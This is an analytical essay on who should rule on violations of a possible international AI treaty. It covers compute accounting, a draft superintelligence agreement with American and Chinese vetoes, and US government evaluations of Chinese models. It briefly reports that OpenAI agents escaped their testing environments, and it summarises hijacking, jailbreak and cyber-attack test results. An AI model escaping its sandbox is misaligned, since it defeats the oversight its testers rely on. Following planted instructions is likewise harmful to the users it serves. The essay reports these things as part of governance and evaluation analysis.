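# Should an International AI Agency's Technical Staff or Its Member States Decide Who Has Broken the Rules?

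## What a secretariat and a council each decide

In most international organisations that police a treaty, two bodies have a say when a member is accused of breaking it. The secretariat is the permanent, salaried staff, led by a director-general or equivalent. The council is a smaller group of member governments that takes the organisation's political decisions between conferences of all the members. Arms control treaties usually leave the ruling to the council. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the usual process. Secretariat officials may raise minor infringements directly with the country concerned, the head of the organisation may take more serious ones to the country or the council, and unresolved cases may go to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),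 which inspects nuclear sites, works in roughly this way.

An agency that enforced limits on advanced AI would not have to copy this arrangement. No such agency exists, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for one as elaborate as the IAEA. Still, anyone who drafts an AI agreement has to say who rules on violations, and there seems to be an unusual reason for choosing the staff. AI systems are hard to judge and change quickly, so on this view diplomats know too little and meet too seldom to make the rulings.

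### From a measurement to a response

"Deciding who broke the rules" covers at least four different jobs, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a treaty limits each training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, to 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement through control of AI chips, uses the term "compute threshold" for the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible and checking has to begin. One government's intelligence service tells the agency that a laboratory in another member state has gone over the limit.

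The agency's inspectors first count 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Electricity records show that the chips ran for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed that would come to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of top speed the total is 6.2 × 10²⁵, well under the legal limit, and at 70% it is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. The result therefore depends heavily on what percentage the inspectors choose. They estimate 45% from the logs and the power draw, which gives 7 × 10²⁵, and they find that a second site used another 4 × 10²⁵.

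The staff next make a factual finding, which states what happened. They need to determine whether the second site continued training the same model or started a new one. After comparing the model's files, they conclude that it was the same model, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in all. They also learn that 1.5 × 10²⁵ of these were repeats, because a crash forced the laboratory to redo almost three weeks of work. Counting duplicated operations is a known difficulty, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out options for "compute accounting" in such cases.

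A finding of breach is a formal conclusion that the facts amount to a violation of the state's obligations. In this case, the accused government argues that there were two training runs, each under the limit, and that the repeated work taught the model nothing, so the correct total is 9.5 × 10²⁵. Measurement can't settle either point. Somebody has to interpret "training run" and then decide whether the state is responsible for a private laboratory that it failed to supervise.

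Last, the council chooses a response. It might demand an explanation, insist that the laboratory delete the model, suspend the state's vote, or refer the finding to another body, usually the Security Council, for action. It might also accept a promise to stop and leave the question of guilt open. In *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), Edward Ifft, a former US State Department official, recommends this last option for some cases and compares it to a civil settlement.

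Sources disagree about which of these jobs count as "verification". UNIDIR defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance, which covers every job except the response. Ifft reserves "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for a judgement "made at the political level". He adds that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This is partly to keep inspections from becoming confrontational and partly because a ruling may need information the inspectors never saw.

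Two honest people could agree on every number in the invented case and still disagree about whether there was a breach. How much room they have to disagree depends on how the treaty is worded. If it had defined a run as all the operations spent on one model, including repeats, the factual finding would have almost settled the question. Tight definitions shift power towards whoever does the measuring, even where the council formally makes the ruling.

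### A scale of staff authority

A secretariat can have a small part in this sequence or nearly all of it.

| Level | What the staff may do | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass on data | Send chip counts and power records to the member states |
| 2 | Interpret data | Advise members that the records point to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 | Publish factual findings | State in the agency's name that one model used that amount across two sites |
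| 4 | Name a breach | Declare that the state has violated the treaty |
| 5 | Trigger consequences | Suspend the state's privileges or refer the case, with no council vote |

The scale expands a distinction in *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) between monitoring bodies that only collect and distribute information and those that can "determine and declare" whether a state complies. Real secretariats vary about as widely. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three full-time staff who help states exchange reports about themselves. The general secretariat of the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, can take member states to court.

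A call for an AI agency with "stronger authority" can therefore mean any move up the scale. One person may use the phrase to mean that the staff should publish their measurements, and another to mean that they should refer a government to the Security Council. A good reason for level 3 may not justify level 5.

The staff's independence also depends on more than their formal powers. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway that states deliberately grant, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once states have put their controls in place. Their example is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. It also matters what happens if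 the council does not act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice "challenge" inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule leaves the final decision with the council but lets the staff act whenever governments fail to organise against them. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives member states more control by letting any single council member veto the technical body's decisions.

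### Why states hand over authority at all

Political scientists distinguish two ways a government can give up control. It can delegate authority to an independent body such as a secretariat, or it can pool authority by accepting joint decisions in which other governments may outvote it. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on both and found almost no correlation (0.02). The International Maritime Organization decides by majority vote, while its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community has the opposite design, with a powerful secretariat and national vetoes. A treaty could therefore strengthen an AI agency's staff without weakening its council, and it could address governments' fear of a runaway bureaucracy separately from their fear of being outvoted by rivals.

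Bradley and Kelley list several benefits that lead states to delegate. A standing body builds expertise through repetition, and it saves time by making ongoing decisions that governments would otherwise have to renegotiate. It also makes promises believable. Each party to an arms treaty may be tempted to cheat once the others have disarmed, so a monitor that will probably expose cheating gives all of them a reason to trust the bargain. In a 2008 study of agreements registered with the UN, Koremenos found some form of delegation in almost half. States most often delegate the settlement of disputes, frequently to a court or an arbitration tribunal. Judges are thus a third candidate for deciding who has broken the rules, though they are easily overlooked in a debate about staff and diplomats.

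Whether rivals will delegate is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues expect delegation to become less likely as states' preferences diverge. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, by Awad and Riquelme, presents a formal model in which states delegate only if they are sufficiently aligned and fairly sure of what the others want. That would be discouraging for any treaty between great powers competing over AI. But Koremenos found that delegation to outside bodies is more common when the parties are more numerous and diverse, and when they face problems of enforcement and uncertainty. These results don't support a confident forecast, though they may not conflict, since the model is about coordinating policies and much of the delegation in her data concerns disputes.

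### The argument from difficulty and speed

The case for the staff comes in many versions. Reduced to its parts, it runs roughly like this:

1. The diplomats on a council cannot assess the technical evidence in an AI case, above all the results of model evaluations.
2. Councils meet too rarely to rule while a ruling can still make a difference.
3. Therefore the secretariat should make findings that stand, meaning that the council cannot simply set them aside.

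Evidence can bear on both premises. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little. A diplomat could follow the invented laboratory's arithmetic in an afternoon, but would struggle to tell which explanation was right if the treaty limited what models can do instead of how much computing they use. Wasil and colleagues name interpreting evaluations as a task for an agency's technical staff. The other side may also try to deceive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

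The first premise is also truer of some governments than of others. Ifft asks how Bolivia could reach an informed view of technical activities in Iran, and observes that small states tend to rely on whatever international body is available. The United States, by contrast, has large analytical organisations. It may know more than the secretariat does, since intelligence services hold back what would reveal their sources; the case against the invented laboratory began with an intelligence tip. Secretariat staff would know more than diplomats, but they might not know enough to judge the hardest cases. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, held that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. A record of councils misreading sound technical findings would strongly support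 the premise, while a record of councils understanding the findings and voting on other grounds would count against it.

A council is fast enough if it can rule before a violation becomes irreversible. That may leave very little time, because a laboratory can copy or release a finished model within days. But treaties determine how long a council takes to rule, and they can require it to act quickly. The US–Russian commission for the START nuclear treaty typically met several times a year, and either party could call a special session. The 12-hour limit on stopping a chemical weapons inspection requires an even faster decision, although a yes-or-no vote on an inspection is much simpler than a ruling on breach.

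Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there are other ways to fix an ignorant or slow council. Diplomats can take advice. The nuclear test ban treaty's data centre gives states expert analysis on request, free of charge if the request is reasonable, and the START commission seated technical experts next to the diplomats. For AI, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed an independent scientific panel that could issue ad hoc reports on new risks but would have no power to rule on anyone. A council that meets too rarely can meet more often, or authorise the staff in advance to freeze a suspect project until it meets. The diplomats' ignorance alone supports level 3 on the scale, because people who cannot check a measurement should not rewrite it. Urgency supports temporary orders, but neither argument is enough to justify level 4.

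The case for staff rulings needs a further premise, that governments would rule badly even when well advised and in session, because they have a stake in the answer. This is plausible. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf 2019) concludes from three treaties that success in resolving compliance disputes often depended more on political considerations than on technical ones. But governments are no more self-interested about AI than about missiles or nerve gas. If self-interest is what justifies staff rulings, the difficulty and speed of AI matter much less to the argument than they first seem to. Supporters also face the possibility that a ruling from better-qualified people would change little, because the obstacle was political all along.

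### Sovereignty, capture and legitimacy

Opponents of staff rulings can accept all the technical points and still object that delegation moves power from domestic institutions to distant officials whom no citizen elected. Hathaway (2008), who broadly favours delegation, sets out this worry in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*. It is most serious in security matters, where, as Bradley and Kelley point out, the preservation of the state is at issue. The burden also differs between states. Bradley and Kelley note that the Dominican Republic and Iran accept the same nuclear restrictions in theory, but only Iran gives up a real option. Under an AI treaty, a country with no advanced laboratory would risk almost nothing by empowering the staff, while the few countries with leading laboratories would let foreign officials rule on a technology they may regard as vital to their defence.

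Hathaway replies that states consent to these arrangements, and that consenting is itself a use of sovereign power. This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because a government that ratifies a limit on "training runs" may find the staff applying those words a few years later to methods that nobody had in mind. Drafters can try to keep up by writing the mandate loosely, but a looser mandate generally makes an international body more independent of the states that created it. The pace of AI was supposed to be a reason for trusting the staff, but it also means that states give up more control when they do.

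A body is captured when its judgements come to serve the firms or states it is meant to judge. Hawkins and colleagues observe that outsiders may bypass governments and try to influence an international organisation's staff directly. An AI agency would be exposed to this because it would recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for AI developers or hope to, and it would need the developers' cooperation to test their models properly. States can also apply pressure, for example through appointments and money; in the 1990s the United States withheld its UN dues until the organisation reformed. Councils are biased too, but everyone knows that a government's vote reflects its interests and can discount it. A captured secretariat is arguably worse, because it would present its biased judgements to the public as technical results.

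A ruling also needs legitimacy, meaning that those expected to accept it believe the body had the right to make it. If the accused state and its allies reject a correct finding, the finding may achieve nothing, or the state may leave the treaty and end the inspections. Governments that vote for a finding commit themselves to it publicly, which makes it harder for them to refuse to act on it later. A finding by staff carries no such commitment. Much of the world might also doubt that the staff were impartial. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven non-UN AI governance initiatives it sampled, and an agency that hired purely on technical experience would probably draw its staff from the countries that already dominate the field.

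The strongest evidence for letting the staff decide comes from Iraq. Ifft argues that after the 2003 invasion failed to turn up the weapons Washington had alleged, most of the world found respected international bodies more credible than any single country. But he compares those bodies with one government acting alone. It is much harder to show that the staff would be more credible than a council of several dozen governments with the inspectors' report in front of it.

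## A draft superintelligence agreement with American and Chinese vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft that would let a single council member overrule the technical staff. Four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. The institute is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, but because the text is complete, a reader can trace clause by clause how an accusation against the United States would be handled.

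### What the staff can do without the council

The Executive Council at first has two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints the Director-General of the secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, to a four-year term that it can end early. Every proactive decision of the council needs consensus, so either government can block one. Either can also veto a decision of the staff.

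The staff's day-to-day powers are nevertheless considerable. A developer must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, open its code and data to the staff, and use only techniques on a list the staff maintain. If monitoring turns up worrying abilities, the staff can order a pause, although tests of what a model can do are often hard to interpret. If they conclude that the available methods cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. These powers belong at level 5 on the scale of staff authority, but the staff use them more like a licensing office than a court, since they don't have to rule that any state has broken the agreement.

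The Director-General can also immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that falls under the agreement, or the boundary of restricted research if delay would create a security risk. Under Article III, these emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. They might end sooner, because the same article gives each member a veto over the staff's decisions and, according to the commentary, rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed". The emergency power covers only the content of the rules, and no article lets the Director-General declare that a state has broken them.

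The council decides whether a government has violated the agreement. Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation first notifies the government it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can take up the case and ask the staff to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a way to settle it. The council has no deadlines. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take "protective actions", which Article XII says include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

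The staff therefore only advise on whether there has been a breach, which puts them at level 2. Article XIII may be an exception. It lets the Director-General release detailed information to the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, and a veto would be little use after publication. However, the clause is in an article about tests on lawfully trained models, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover a suspected violation.

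### An American run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose an American laboratory secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft's main limit of 10²⁴. The run is still small by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about as much compute to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

The run would not need much hardware either. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations at half their top speed. The illegal run is 300 times bigger, so it would need about 35,000 chip-days, or 585 chips running for two months. At the draft's 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $18 million.

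Washington would have less room to argue about definitions than the government in the earlier hypothetical case, which claimed that one training run was two. Article II counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as a training run. It treats every run after the first as "post-training", with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. To reach 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in instalments, the laboratory would need one run at the main limit and 20 more at the lower one, and Chinese inspectors would have to approve them all. The draft has no express rule for adding instalments together, so a lawyer might still argue that they should be counted separately.

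Now suppose that an informant tells Beijing about the run, and Beijing complains.

| Step | Rule in the draft | Can Washington stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing | The laboratory has already avoided this step by hiding the run |
| Complaint | Beijing notifies Washington, the Director-General and the council | No, though Washington can send an empty reply |
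| Inspection | The council agrees by consensus, and the host must open the site within 24 hours | Yes, by withholding consent; it can also reject individual inspectors |
| Technical review | The council may ask the staff for documents and closed sessions | Probably, since proactive council decisions need consensus |
| Finding of breach | The council determines that there was a violation | Yes, by withholding consent |
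| Penalty | The council demands hardware or calls for sanctions | Yes, by withholding consent |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | A party asks for action | Yes, with its veto as a permanent member |
| Protective action | A state acts alone on "credible evidence" | Not by any vote |

Article XI does not require an accused member to abstain. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, and it might be one when the complaint is about a country without a veto, such as Brazil, but when the complaint is about the United States or China, the accused government holds one of the two vetoes.

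China would still have plenty of information to examine. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort. The staff must pass everything they receive to both governments, unfiltered. Chinese analysts could therefore compare the American register of chips with satellite images, intercepted communications and the accounts of insiders, to whom the parties must offer asylum. The United States also agrees not to deliberately hide anything from this kind of surveillance.

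How much these sources would establish depends partly on the size of the site. The drafters think that intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A site with 585 chips falls in the doubtful range, so Beijing might never find it without the informant. Once Beijing knew the location, the number of chips and the dates, it could easily calculate that the chips would have passed the limit of 10²⁴ operations even at 17% of their top speed. But these figures would not show that the chips were training a model, since they might have been running a finished one or forecasting the weather. To rule that out, Beijing would need logs, code or a witness.

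It could make a simpler accusation under Article V, which forbids any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared facility. An undeclared building with 585 H100s breaks that rule whatever the chips are computing. Violations that inspectors or spies can confirm by counting objects need much less interpretation than violations that depend on what a computer did. That may make this limit the most useful part of the draft for anyone who wants findings that a hostile government can't easily dispute.

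If Washington blocks the council from finding a breach, Beijing can act without it. Article XII lets any party act on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, and Article II presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit has that purpose. Except in an emergency, the state should try measures such as sanctions first, and it must publish a statement of its purpose and targets. The council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so Beijing could block a finding that it had gone too far.

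On paper the council may declare a breach, but in practice each of the two governments decides for itself. The drafters seem aware of this. They set short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting, and they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. An attack on an American data centre would risk war between nuclear powers, so China would more likely respond to a suspected American breach by resuming large training runs of its own. That would also break the agreement, and China could veto any finding that it had done so.

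### The case for the vetoes

The drafters included the vetoes mainly because they think no agreement would work without both countries. They expect powerful states to join only on terms that suit their security and economic interests, and they describe the council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". They also want as few governments as possible involved in changing the text, so that it can keep up with the technology. They believe separate American and Chinese verification gives each side the assurance it needs with the least loss of autonomy. They also want a check on overzealous actors who might impose misguided restrictions with little public benefit.

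The argument about participation is hard to rebut. If the United States or China would refuse to join without a veto, granting one loses nothing, because a stronger council would have no jurisdiction over the laboratories that matter most. The arrangement also suits two governments that would trust their own intelligence services over a new secretariat.

The argument from flexibility is weaker. Consensus makes the limits hard to loosen, which the drafters consider a strength because neither government can relax them alone under short-term pressure. But it also makes them equally hard to tighten. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years while one government refused to lower the limit, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The research restrictions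 are meant to slow this trend, though the drafters acknowledge that some progress may occur despite them. The Director-General's emergency power can overcome a council member's refusal for at most a month.

### States without a vote

If the laboratory had been French, the United States and China could have ordered the inspection, found a breach and called for sanctions without France having a vote at any stage. France would have had a say only in the choice of inspectors. Other parties may complain, request inspections, send recommendations to the council and attend a review conference every three years. The council may invite those it chooses to its discussions. It can also amend the agreement for all parties once its own members agree.

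A state that objects can leave after 12 months' notice. During that time it must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still face protective actions after it leaves. Hathaway's defence of delegation, that states consent to it, is weak here. France would have consented to a text that two other governments could rewrite, and it could leave only by giving up or disabling that hardware.

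The draft allows for more council members but takes no position on who they should be. Adding members would not by itself make it easier to find a state in breach, because under a consensus rule each new member gains a veto. Expanding the council from two members to five would raise the number of governments it could never find in breach from two to five. The new members would gain a voice, but states outside the council would be no better off.

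A different voting rule would change more. The drafters modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but dropped its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object. Even on a council of two, that rule would require both votes to block an inspection, so Washington could not prevent the inspection of its laboratory without Beijing's help. On a council of 20, it would need 15 votes. The drafters also say they modelled their council on the IAEA's board, but that board is far larger and can outvote a member. The United States might refuse to join on such terms, though giving up the veto on inspections is a much smaller concession than giving it up on findings of breach. A drafter could drop the first veto and keep the second.

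Another approach is to make the experts more independent but not have them decide who has broken the rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed a scientific panel of this kind, and one now exists. Its co-chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments that July. An international expert body has therefore already presented facts that embarrass an American company. But a scientific panel could hardly find a hidden site with 585 chips without its own inspectors or intelligence.

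### What Washington and Beijing say now

The United States and China, which would hold the vetoes, explained their positions on 23 September 2026 at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected concerns about control as a reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation).

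A government that rejects the institution will not accept adverse findings from it. The vetoes in the draft would do little to meet this objection, because Kratsios objected to being constrained at all. They would protect Washington from a formal ruling, but the agreement would still cap American training runs and give Chinese inspectors a say over what American laboratories may train. His remarks don't settle whether the United States would accept narrower checks agreed directly with Beijing, and they give no reason to think it would accept a secretariat's findings about American laboratories.

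China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much more favourable. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, under a framework based on broad consensus that gives developing countries more say. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive blocs. None of this commits China to accept a ruling against itself. Such a framework is unlikely to produce findings that a major power opposes, and China has a veto in the Security Council. A council of two would also be hard to reconcile with his call for developing countries to have more say, although it would give Beijing more power than almost any other design.

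China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Eight more soon followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members, and the United States is not. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation's priorities are to build members' AI skills, match suppliers with users and support the UN's work, and its principles include respect for national sovereignty. SESEC's list of priorities does not include checking whether members keep to limits. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and could in theory create one to monitor compliance, but the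 staff would still answer to governments, and a finding against the host country seems very unlikely.

Russia's position leaves even less room for staff rulings. 尚 and 谭 report that its deputy UN representative told the Security Council that each state should decide on controls at the national level, and that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. France wanted common rules within the UN and stronger oversight. Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. Two European governments and a developer thus called for outside checks, while the states most likely to be found in violation opposed them or kept to general principles.

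Washington and Beijing have, however, reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents, which it describes as one of the three levels at which AI governance moved forward that month. Two governments can tell each other about an accident without deciding whether anyone broke a rule, so neither has to accept a judgement from the other or from a third party. The path suggested for the superintelligence agreement begins in roughly this way, with joint declarations and limited sharing of information. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs come next, and binding limits only later. An incident deal may build the habit of exchanging facts, but it is still much easier for a government to accept a rival's facts after an accident than to accept them as proof of a violation.

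In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks within a year and warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). An oversight body would need the power to publish unwelcome facts about the leading countries, and only those countries can grant the access needed to gather them. If enforcement went through the Security Council, any of its five permanent members could block it, while the superintelligence draft gives vetoes only to the United States and China.

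## The US government's tests of Chinese AI models

The United States has published several evaluations of AI models, and these are a better basis than invented examples for judging whether diplomats could follow one. Since September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. No treaty limited these models, so CAISI was not ruling on a breach. But it was measuring a rival country's AI on behalf of a government and announcing the results, and outsiders have had time to scrutinize them.

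### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

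| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at a similar level of performance | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacking of AI agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
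| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

Hijacking means planting instructions in something a model reads while it works for a user, such as an email, so that the model does the attacker's task instead. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse.

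A diplomat can read this table, but it is harder to notice what the comparisons leave out. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper US model as GPT-5 mini, which matched DeepSeek's performance at a lower price. The large performance lead belonged to the best US model, so the comparisons did not require any single American model to be both much better and cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the tests also left out DeepSeek's newer V3.2.

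The announcement of the results was political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes it as saying that including models in the tests did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and as warning that the measurements had known "methodological limitations".

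The angriest reply, Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford is an open-source advocate who builds uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument. He objects that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it looked for Chinese bias but never for American bias. His second complaint is only partly fair, since CAISI did test gpt-oss, which is also open. His complaint about bias is stronger, although the president's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in the AI of adversaries. An evaluator with that mandate could give a one-sided picture even if all its measurements were correct.

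### How testers arrive at a score

The choice of tasks can greatly affect a test's result. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its list in advance, so it did not pick tasks after seeing the results. But a list with more mathematics and less software would have made the gap look smaller, because V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics (96–97% against 96–100%) and was far behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%).

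Keeping tasks private also protects the test. Once a task is public, it can end up in developers' training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen the answer. An international agency would therefore need some of the secrecy Hartford dislikes.

When testing ability, CAISI ran American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published results. Small details still affected scores. For the mathematics tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks only for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

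Someone also has to decide what counts as success. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with partial credit for 16 intermediate steps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, scored 32%. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest American models did that on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A treaty could count Kimi K3's result as 32% or as zero, depending on whether its drafters cared about partial progress or only completed attacks.

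Scores can also differ between two tests of the same model. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9, but the joint British and American report later that month put it at 24%. The difference is small and may come from how the tests were set up, but it would matter if a legal limit lay between the two figures.

CAISI combines its benchmark results using a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and a model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and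 V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task, so V4 should solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. CAISI converts the gap into months by looking at when American models reached V4's level.

The last step, inferring risk from a score, requires information the benchmark doesn't provide. The Kimi K3 evaluation included a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had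 put in for the attacker. How dangerous the model would be to a bank or a hospital depends on their defences, which a test of the model can't measure.

### Thirty-three tasks out of sixty

Suppose a treaty bans the release of any model that can pass more than half of an agreed set of 60 dangerous tasks. The agency's staff test a model and it passes 33, or 55%. If the 60 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the staff might have set, the usual formula for a 95% interval is

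p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share passed and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.55 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 42% to 68%. The true rate could easily be below half, so by this standard the staff have not established a breach. They would need at least 38 passes, or a much longer test. At a score of 55%, it would take about 380 tasks to push the bottom of the interval above 50%.

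A second team tests the same model with better prompts, more tools and more time for each task. The model passes 45 of the 60 tasks, or 75%, with a confidence interval of about 64% to 86%. The breach now looks clear, although the model has not changed.

The new score lies outside the first team's interval because the formula accounts only for luck in which tasks the staff chose, not for how hard they tried. A diplomat who took "42% to 68%" as the full range of doubt would have been badly misled. Z.ai's prompt seems to have added about 5–10 percentage points in mathematics. On a 60-task test, a swing of that size would be three to six passes, and here a swing of five passes would change the verdict.

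If weak elicitation lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the measured gap between countries may still be about right. But a treaty limit is absolute, so the errors would not cancel. The accused government could say that the second team had created the ability by coaching the model, and its accusers could say that the first team had barely tried. They would be disagreeing about what "can pass" means in the treaty. Drafters could fix the tools and computing budget in advance, as CAISI does for its own tests, but then a state could comply on paper with a model that performs far better when a determined user works with it.

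### Disagreement among specialists

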